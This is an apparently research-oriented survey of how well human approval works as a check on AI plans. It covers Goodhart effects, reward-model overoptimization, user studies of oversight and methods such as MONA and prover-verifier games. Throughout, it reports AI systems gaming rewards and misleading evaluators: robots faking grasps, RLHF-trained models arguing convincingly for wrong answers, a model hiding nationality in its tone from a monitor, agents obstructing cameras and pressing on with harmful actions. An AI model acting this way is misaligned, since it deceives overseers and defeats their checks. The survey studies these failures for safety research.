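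## What happens when plans are selected for approval

Even an AI that answers every question honestly has to choose which plan to propose. If an operator stops 55% of bad plans, that rate applies to a particular mix of plans. An AI that searches for plans the operator will approve will tend to find bad plans from the 45% that the operator misses. This is a *Goodhart effect*, in which a measure, here human approval, stops tracking what it stood for once plans are selected to score well on it.

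This selection doesn't require an AI that wants to please anyone. Training can reward whatever people rated highly, and a planner can draft many plans and show only the one it ranks first. The operator can also do the selecting by refusing a plan and asking for another, as Jiro suggested doing with the genie. Suppose every plan the AI has for some task is bad, and the operator refuses 90% of them. After 20 independent proposals, the chance that the operator has approved one is

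1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

In practice, an operator who had just refused several bad plans would probably become suspicious, so this figure is too high. But an operator who needs the job done may become less fussy.

### Choosing the best of a thousand plans

Approval can still be useful when plans are selected for it. Suppose the operator's approval of a plan is a score equal to the plan's true value plus an error. Value and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the AI picks a plan at random, the error is as likely to lower the plan's score as to raise it.

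Now suppose the AI drafts 1,000 plans and proposes the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The top plan therefore scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for dividing such a score. The share that comes from true value is

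variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

The two variances are equal here, so half of the 4.6 is error.

| Plans drafted | Approval score of the top plan | Its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The approved plan is worth half its score, but drafting more plans still leads to better ones. An operator who knew how large their errors usually were could adjust the score down to account for them.

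This depends on very large errors being extremely rare. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* of at least 1. Among 1,000 plans, the top score is then typically around 38, although the highest true value is still only about 3.2. The top-scoring plan is nearly always the one with the largest error, and its true value averages less than 0.1. With a million plans, that average falls to about 0.003, so drafting more plans makes the selected plan worse on average.

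An error like this is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the contrast is general. They considered the average value of plans whose value plus error exceeds some threshold. If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, this average returns to what it would be with no selection as the threshold rises. It grows without limit if the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit.

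Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, networks that learn to predict which output people would prefer. They examined the scores of 30,000 random sequences of text fragments and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, and searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The results mostly looked light-tailed, which is reassuring about those models. But nobody has shown that an operator's errors about plans are also light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues point out that error and value are probably not independent in practice.

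Limiting the range of scores also helps, because an operator who can only say yes or no can't give a terrible plan a score of 38. But a limited range doesn't help if the harm itself makes the plan look better.

### Harms that make a plan look better

An AI that ignores ambulances can paint a city's cars faster and more cheaply than one that keeps a lane open for them. If the report omits the ambulances, the operator sees only the savings. Suppose one plan in 1,000 hides a harm like this and looks better than every plan that doesn't. If the AI drafts *n* plans and proposes the most attractive, the chance that it proposes a harmful one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

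| Plans drafted | Chance that the top plan is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

The operator is equally perceptive in every row. They could be very good, since if a tenth of all plans were harmful and the operator recognised 99% of the harmful ones, one hidden harm per 1,000 plans would remain. A test of 200 random plans would have an 82% chance of including no hidden harm. Such a test measures how often the operator makes mistakes on ordinary plans, which is little evidence of how often they will make mistakes on plans that come out on top of a long search.

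Drafting fewer plans reduces the risk. Drafting 10 instead of 1,000 cuts the chance of harm from 63% to 1%, but in the example with normal errors it also halves the true value of the chosen plan. The AI could instead draft many plans and choose at random among those the operator would accept, which keeps the risk near 0.1%. Arbital lists a version of this, "mild optimization", as an open problem. The AI would stop searching once it found a good enough plan, but a plan to build a second AI that searches much harder might also count as good enough.

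The criterion for ranking plans also matters. A forum commenter posting as Eli sketched a planner that would simulate hundreds or even millions of plans, rank them with a model of the user, and show the user the best. Eli had almost written that it should rank them by how likely the user was to approve them, then realised that this would favour plans that deceive the user. Ranking them by how much the user would like them seems better, but Eli still worried that the search would find blind spots in the user model.

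Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result about anything that a measure leaves out. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes compete. A robot receives a measure that covers only some of them and keeps raising it for as long as it can. They showed that:

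- If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.
- If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the person ends up below any level of welfare one cares to name, however well off they were at the start.

The second result holds under a condition that roughly means pushing any attribute to an extreme eventually costs more than it is worth.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers choose to measure only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement, which is harder. They leave out diversity, which is about as hard to measure as engagement, and well-being, which is much harder. Here is how this could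 go with invented starting values, if no attribute can fall below zero:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Measured total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Up to the midpoint, the measure and the true total rise together. Someone who compared the two at that point would conclude that the measure worked well.

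An operator's approval is more flexible than a fixed measure, since the operator can object to any fall in well-being they hear about. The theorem still applies to whatever they don't hear about, as long as the AI keeps searching for plans that look better on everything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting the person change the measure at regular intervals as they see how resources have shifted, and prove that in theory this can make them better off. For an operator, this would mean approving short plans and inspecting the results between them, which only works if a decline is slow enough for somebody to notice and reverse.

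A measure can also go wrong by slightly overvaluing a step towards the goal. In the main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a goal with a very large reward, M, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state with no reward. An intermediate state helps the agent reach the goal but has a reward of −1 for every moment spent there. If the measure instead gives that state a reward of only a twentieth of M, the agent scores best by staying there for ever, which is in truth worse than doing nothing. Similarly, an operator who likes plans that raise money for a hospital might keep approving fundraisers without the hospital ever being built.

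### Measuring the rise and fall

These models show that too much selection can be harmful, but not when it starts to be. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, ran the first systematic measurements in 2022. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) played the part of the people. The experiment went as follows:

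1. A language model answers a wide range of requests.
2. The gold model picks the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn to predict those choices.
4. The researchers select answers that the proxy scores highly, and check how the gold model scores them.

They selected answers in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the proxy's favourite. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model itself to earn higher proxy scores. They measured the amount of selection by a distance *d*, the square root of a standard statistical measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would write anyway. For best-of-*n* sampling,

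d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The gold score R then followed these formulas, with constants α and β that depended on the proxy:

- best-of-*n* sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For example, with invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-*n* sampling peaks at 1 with about 150 answers and falls to about 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

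Independent normal errors can slow the improvement but can't reverse it, so something else must explain the fall. Gao and colleagues used an existing list of four kinds of Goodhart effect:

- **Regressional:** selection favours outputs with lucky errors, as in the example of 1,000 plans.
- **Extremal:** selection leads to outputs unlike any the measure was based on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.
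- **Causal:** the measure rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it.
- **Adversarial:** the AI deliberately manipulates the measure.

They attributed most of the fall to the extremal kind. This is worrying for unanticipated consequences, because an operator's judgment is also likely to be worst on plans unlike any the operator has seen. They didn't expect the adversarial kind because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that their formulas might fail for models capable of it.

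*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods. Correcting for answer length did not solve the overoptimization problem and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much selection a given number of human judgments can support. In their mathematical model, the largest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

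√(the smaller of K and ln M)

where K equals *d*² and M is the number of comparisons that people have made. More selection than ln M adds nothing and risks doing harm. They tested this using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests. The best improvement each proxy could achieve closely followed the square root of ln M. By that formula, collecting 500 times as many judgments raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

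This gives developers a useful rule for how hard to search, but the rule probably overstates how well human approval works. The gold model defines what is good in these experiments, so it can't be wrong. But if people all overlook the same harm, training the proxy on more of their judgments only makes it miss that harm more reliably. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work. Aouad and colleagues also discuss a 2026 model by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in which an agent that selects from a very large range of outcomes will probably cause a catastrophe.

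### Learning to look right

A robot has already learned to exploit a mistake that a gold model can't make. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that, like the backflipping one, learned from people's judgments, this time to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

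A comment on Arbital retells a similar story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team showed a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to do whatever it would recognise as success. No person judged the results in this second stage, and the robot learned to hold the block where it looked slotted to its cameras but was far from the slot. The team apparently fixed this by giving the robot information about its joint positions.

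Training tried many movements and kept the ones that scored well. A convincing fake was easier to find than a real grasp, so neither robot needed any concept of deception to produce one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* argues more generally that if an AI can do bad things that look better than they are, training on human feedback can reward it for doing them. A planner could produce the kind of summary Armstrong imagined, which describes a lobotomy as a cure, in the same way, without intending to lie.

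Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the same thing happens with text. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training language models on people's preferences. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and gave 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program. For 250 questions per task, these evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and they earned more for correct judgments.

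Training the models on these evaluators' ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. For the passages, they used one reward model based on ratings of similar arguments and another based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

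| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for correctness, it misled people far less often, so the problem seems to come from the imperfect reward rather than from training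 in general.

Later work has weakened this result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that, in about 86% to 88% of examples, the model received too little text to work out the answer. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could judge an argument only by whether it sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model and provided the full passages, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the conflict between reward and accuracy disappeared.

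The critics reran only one of the three cases and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They did not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who said that cutting texts short is common in practice. They also said they withheld the passage from the reward model because real people with little time can't check long documents either.

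The critique is convincing about the numbers, which probably overstate how much ordinary training teaches models to mislead. The reply still partly applies to plan approval, because an operator who has never thought about ambulances is in much the same position as a judge who never saw the passage. The two sets of results suggest that training can favour right answers when the model can find them and they earn approval, but favours persuasion when the model can't find them or the judge can't recognise them.

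Christiano had argued something similar on Arbital. Yudkowsky worried that an AI trying to make people certain that an object is a burrito might produce a bizarre object that exploits some quirk of human perception. Christiano replied that an AI able to learn what is definitely a burrito could earn a high reward by making one. This argument works if no fake scores higher than a real burrito. But a plan with a hidden harm can score higher than a harmless plan when the harm makes it cheaper or faster.

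### Approving a step without rewarding its results

One way to weaken the search for such plans is to change what the AI gets credit for. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for all the rewards that follow it. Training can therefore strengthen an odd early step because it makes some later trick work, even if nobody understands the connection. Under MONA, an action earns only

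its immediate reward + an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later

The overseer judges each action without seeing what it led to. The AI can still learn to act with the distant future in mind, but it gains nothing from a step whose purpose the overseer can't see. The overseer rewards useful steps as well as final goals, but the AI has no reason to repeat a step just to collect its reward again, because no action earns credit for later rewards.

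The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. Ordinary training produced very easy tests and poor programs that passed them. MONA produced lower measured scores, but its programs did better on tests that the model had not written.

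In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to accept or reject it. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor detected almost none of this. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

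In the third experiment, a simulated agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole, and a camera ended the task once it recorded a block going in. The agent with ordinary training used one block to obstruct the camera's view, then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one block.

In small, artificial tests, MONA prevented tricks that the overseer could not detect, without giving the overseer any more information. It removes much of the pressure towards hidden harms that increase reward later in a task.

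MONA does not help when a model can carry out the whole trick in one step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that contains the expected answers to the tests, or persuade the overseer that a useless step was valuable. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, but an operator who approves an entire plan at once is judging one very large step. MONA also gives the overseer no new knowledge. If painting every car on the same morning looks efficient and nobody thinks of the ambulances, the overseer will still approve the plan.

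Selecting plans for approval can also exclude good ones. In a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go, the program AlphaGo made a move that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An AI trained with MONA would probably not learn a move like that, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues considered this too great a drawback for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could usually still find and correct. They developed the method for AI whose strategies people can no longer follow.

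The protection also disappears if actual results influence approval. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the job and based approval on how good the decision was. The model being trained went back to conveying nationality through its tone, because the copy responded to that tone. Using a better forecaster could cause the same problem. If the overseer based approval on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score without explaining why.

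This makes MONA hard to combine with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, which relies on people learning from results. An operator who discovers that the last paint job blocked the ambulances should ask about ambulances next time. But if the AI's reward for a plan depends on how the results look afterwards, training can again favour plans that make the results look good.

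## Experiments on people checking AI plans and work

In most of the experiments on selection, a program stood in for the person who approves. Since 2025 researchers have also measured how well real people check what AI agents propose. Both the share of bad proposals that people stopped and the share of sound ones they refused matter in each study, because an operator could stop every bad proposal by refusing everything, but would then get no work done.

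People in these experiments usually checked for errors against a known standard, such as an instruction or a rule they could reread. But an operator can compare a plan with their instructions line by line and still miss a consequence they didn't anticipate.

### Plans for everyday chores

The study closest to plan approval is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025). The researchers gave people recruited online six everyday tasks to do with an assistant built on GPT-3.5, already an old model, and analysed the results from 248 participants. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers rated three of the plans as flawed and three as sound. The plan for the currency task, for example, put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it always left out one of the transactions.

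About half the participants saw plans they could not edit and said whether they trusted each one to produce a correct result. The last column shows how often the plans led to a correct result when the assistant worked alone.

| Chore | Plan | People who distrusted it | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 16% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 16% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 6% | 44% |
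| Set alarms | Sound | 4% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 15% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 19% | 6% |

On average, people distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones, so their distrust did not distinguish between the two. In the last column, however, the two plans that almost always failed drew somewhat more distrust than the other four, which averaged about 10%. Participants could not reject a plan, so these figures measure only distrust, which is weaker than refusal.

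Other participants could edit the plans. When the assistant then carried them out alone, editing raised the success rate for the currency task from 0% to 10% but lowered it for the alarms from 95% to 75%. The trip plan was fine, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. An operator who approved only the plan could not have caught that error. Letting people correct each step as it happened raised the trip's success rate from 6% to 23%.

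### Breaking a stated rule

An approval request can look harmless because the harm lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

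The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens, three of which differed mainly in how much they showed:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action and its details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
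| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |

More information helped considerably, though part of the gain may come from reminding people of the restriction, which the first two screens left out. Even with all the information, people approved about a third of the harmful requests. They also took more than twice as long as people with the short description and refused more of the harmless requests.

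Programmers can also test the work, but they still miss many defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but broke a requirement in the task description. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 hidden defects, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

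In one task, the code for a customer's bill ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got with each of the 71 defects:

- In 65 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory test.
- In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task.
- In 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect.
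- In 30 they recognised what the evidence meant.
- In 26 they then fixed the defect. They fixed two more by other routes.

Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases (86%) where they had the evidence in front of them. Most of the failures were in the other cases, about half of all cases, where participants never produced the evidence. An operator reading a plan usually can't produce such evidence either, and depends on the AI to include it in the report.

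### Harms that nobody had mentioned

An assistant that reads someone's bank transactions to help with a travel budget may not break any rule the person has stated. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested requests like this on 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them. Every request described the action in plain words. Real prompts are often less clear. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of user reports, found prompts that displayed commands instead of their effects on files.

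One group of 34 people, asked to approve or deny every action, approved 40% of the unnecessary ones and refused about 6% of the necessary ones. Nearly 90% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind. They approved the other six unnecessary actions 32% of the time. These included permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

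Stopping two thirds of the more intrusive actions is a fairly good result, but it is hard to say how much of it came from participants noticing something new. Before the day began, they answered questions about spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, so they already had these kinds of harm in mind. On the other hand, not every approval was a false approval, because Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not require it, whatever the participant thought of it. Someone who approved the $12 travel insurance, for example, may simply have wanted it.

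Another 35 people first set a rule for each of the four kinds of action: allow it, ask me, or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unnecessary actions the assistant asked them about. Overall, including actions their rules settled automatically, 60% of the unnecessary actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. The two designs differed in several ways, so the study does not establish why. But it suggests that people who put off a decision until they can see the case may not be strict when they make it.

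Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built harms into websites using 16 manipulative designs, such as settings switched on in advance. Their 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. Nobody told them what the study was about. They could skip a task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

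Participants avoided the harmful default settings 80% of the time when watching the agent, compared with 33% when working alone. For important information that a site had hidden, the figures were 33% and 20%. But they avoided unnecessary registration less often when watching (25%) than when working alone (40%). Each figure comes from only about 11 people.

Participants avoided more manipulation when they watched the agent than when they did tasks alone, even though they noticed less of it. They reported seeing none in 66% of the tasks they watched and 59% of those they did alone. Many stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This is a point in favour of approval, since an operator can prevent a harm without identifying it. But the experiment couldn't measure how often people would stop an agent that was doing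 nothing wrong, because every task contained some manipulation and skipping a task counted as avoiding it.

Professionals also miss requirements that nobody has written down. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 14 software engineers about security and right afterward watched them use an AI to write code in which security mattered. None mentioned security in their first request to the AI. Two caught serious flaws. One, with about a year and a half of experience, knew how the program should have controlled access. The other finished the task and then asked the AI what security problems remained, a question a person can ask without anticipating any particular flaw. The study is too small to give a reliable rate.

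The lowest detection rates come from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which 303 people did realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one case, a note hidden in a résumé skewed the agent's hiring advice. Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it. Detecting such an attack is much harder than judging an honest plan, because the compromised agent is in effect working against its user and does not disclose the harm.

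The studies used different people, tasks and harms, so comparing their rates is risky. Still, Yan's participants stopped most of the intrusive actions when a plain sentence described each one, while hardly anyone noticed a harm that the agent did not mention. The programmers' results fit this pattern. Whether operators see the relevant fact seems to matter more than how well they judge it.

### Accepting what the machine suggests

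*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for independent evidence. In 1983, long before AI agents, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when something fails. Later research found that people monitor a machine less closely when it is usually reliable.

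This can happen quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best. One of Tang and colleagues' participants described a related problem while shopping with an AI agent: "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

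Automation bias explains only part of the failure, because the programmers made some extra check in over 90% of cases but often checked the wrong thing. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their first three tasks. They were no more likely to check in the second round, but their checks were better targeted. Showing operators what they missed may therefore help more than telling them to be careful. That is difficult with unanticipated consequences, because operators may not discover them until long after approving the plan, if ever.

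Expertise does not always help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. But Li and colleagues found that technical experts were often easier to deceive, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. Experts may be better at finding departures from a standard they know, but no better at noticing problems the standard doesn't cover.

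Earlier evidence about simpler algorithms was also discouraging. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that the vast majority of research showed that people cannot provide the oversight such policies demand. Green added that the policies give a false sense of security and make it easier for vendors and policymakers to escape responsibility for harm. The 2026 experiments support a milder version of the first claim, since people with useful information stopped roughly half to two thirds of harmful requests, which is well short of reliable. The programmers' confidence in code they had failed to fix supports the worry about false security.

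*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 recent experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination brought gains where people were better than the AI, and losses where the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date, still finds an average loss, of 0.35 standard deviations.

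These results are evidence against using human approval to get more answers right, especially as AI overtakes people at more tasks. They are weaker evidence against using it to prevent rare disasters. An operator who wrongly refuses ten sound plans and stops one that would have deleted every backup makes decisions less accurate on average, but the company would probably still be glad that someone checked the plans.

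### The experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies recorded what each participant had thought of before seeing the agent's proposal, so they don't show how often people notice a consequence that had not occurred to them. Testing more rules would not show this either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the ways agents might fail, because designers make them flexible enough to handle situations that nobody has planned for.

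A direct test could work like this:

1. Each participant gives an agent a task in their own words, then lists everything they would not want it to do and everything they think could go wrong.
2. They review about 20 plans for such tasks, only one of which has a seriously harmful side effect. If their list already covers it, the experimenters leave that case out of the main result.
3. The experimenters randomly assign one of three reports on the harmful plan. The first is the agent's own report. The second adds the harm in plain words among fifty harmless effects. The third states the harm by itself.
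4. The participant approves or refuses each plan and gives a reason, so that a lucky refusal doesn't count as noticing the harm.
5. Afterwards, the experimenters explain the side effect fully and ask whether the participant would still approve. They do the same for some harmless effects, to see whether people object to anything that an experimenter points out.

Step 5 would reveal the false approvals, and comparing the three reports would show where checking fails. Refusals should be most common when the harm appears alone. If they fell sharply when it appeared among fifty other effects, that would mean people overlook it in a long report. If they fell further with the agent's own report, that would mean the agent leaves the harm out or describes it badly.

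The last step lets each participant, rather than the experimenters, decide what counts as harmful, because people disagree about this. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), their agreement on which were risky scored only 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agents already cause suitable side effects. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long computer tasks, includes checks that caught GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 doing harm while making progress on the tasks. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes an automated method for finding harmless instructions that lead agents into unsafe actions. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks where a page they had to open showed that going ahead would cause harm. In every run, a DeepSeek agent received that page before deciding, but it still went ahead in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on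 where the fact appeared. Agents hardly ever both did the harmful thing and told the user about it, so an agent's own report might do much worse than the other two.

If people catch about half the harms, measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points would take only about 385 participants who each see one harmful plan. Testing three versions of the report would take about 1,155, plus extra people to replace those who had anticipated the harm. At 40 seconds per plan, each participant would spend about 13 minutes reviewing plans.

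### Real stakes and months of routine

Participants in laboratory experiments don't risk their own savings when they approve a plan. One of the programmers told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check serious work more carefully, so experiments may underestimate how well careful operators check plans. Operators who know their own business may also spot harms that a volunteer would miss.

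Other features of experiments probably make people look better than they would be at work. Harmful requests are common in most of these studies, and participants know that someone is watching. In Hossain and colleagues' study, half the requests were harmful. If only 1 in 100 were harmful and people with the short description kept refusing at the same rates, then out of 10,000 requests they would correctly refuse 45 and wrongly refuse about 825. People who found that nearly all their refusals were mistaken would probably start refusing less often, and so miss more harmful requests.

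Experienced users also do more than approve or reject what an agent proposes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes how software developers supervise coding agents at work. The developers start supervising while they configure the agent and plan the job, and they keep checking as it proceeds. An experiment that starts with a finished plan leaves out the planning stage, when people can shape the plan and may prevent some of the harm.

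Short sessions also reveal little about doing this work every day. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed tutors who reviewed large numbers of AI conversations over three months. The tutors found the work unstimulating and remained unsure whether their interventions made any difference, even after the researchers changed the interface. Operators who refuse plans may have the same doubt, because they may never learn whether those plans would have caused harm.

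## Experiments on making plans easier to check

People who check an AI's work usually recognise a fault once they have evidence of it, so helping them get that evidence could matter a great deal. Some help only makes it easier to test claims the AI has already made, but to catch an unanticipated consequence, an operator needs help that raises issues nobody asked about. The helper can also be wrong, and someone has to notice when it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most research on verifying AI outputs either uses the checks to train a model or assumes the checker makes no mistakes.

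### Training an AI to write checkable solutions

*Legibility* is how easily a person can follow a plan and check it correctly. Training can reduce it by accident. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first rewarded a language model only for getting school maths problems right. The model improved at maths, but it began solving each problem several times, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. As training went on, people given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

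The researchers then trained a model to write for a weaker reader. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scored how convincing they were. In their main example, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Each round went as follows:

1. The verifier studies right and wrong solutions to problems with known answers, and learns to score the right ones higher.
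2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong ones that do.
3. The researchers add these solutions to the training examples and train a new verifier from scratch.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People also judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, although the prover had trained only against a small model. By the end, the prover's helpful solutions were as easy to check as they had been before training, and more of them were correct. But the method also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes. In a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws, the sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch.

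Training a model to be legible made it less accurate. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be right, according to Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). Kim and Lee avoided this loss by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. The solver got 57.0% right and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained to do both jobs got only 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The rewriting model also only has to reach the same answer as the solver, so its explanation may not match how the solver reached that answer.

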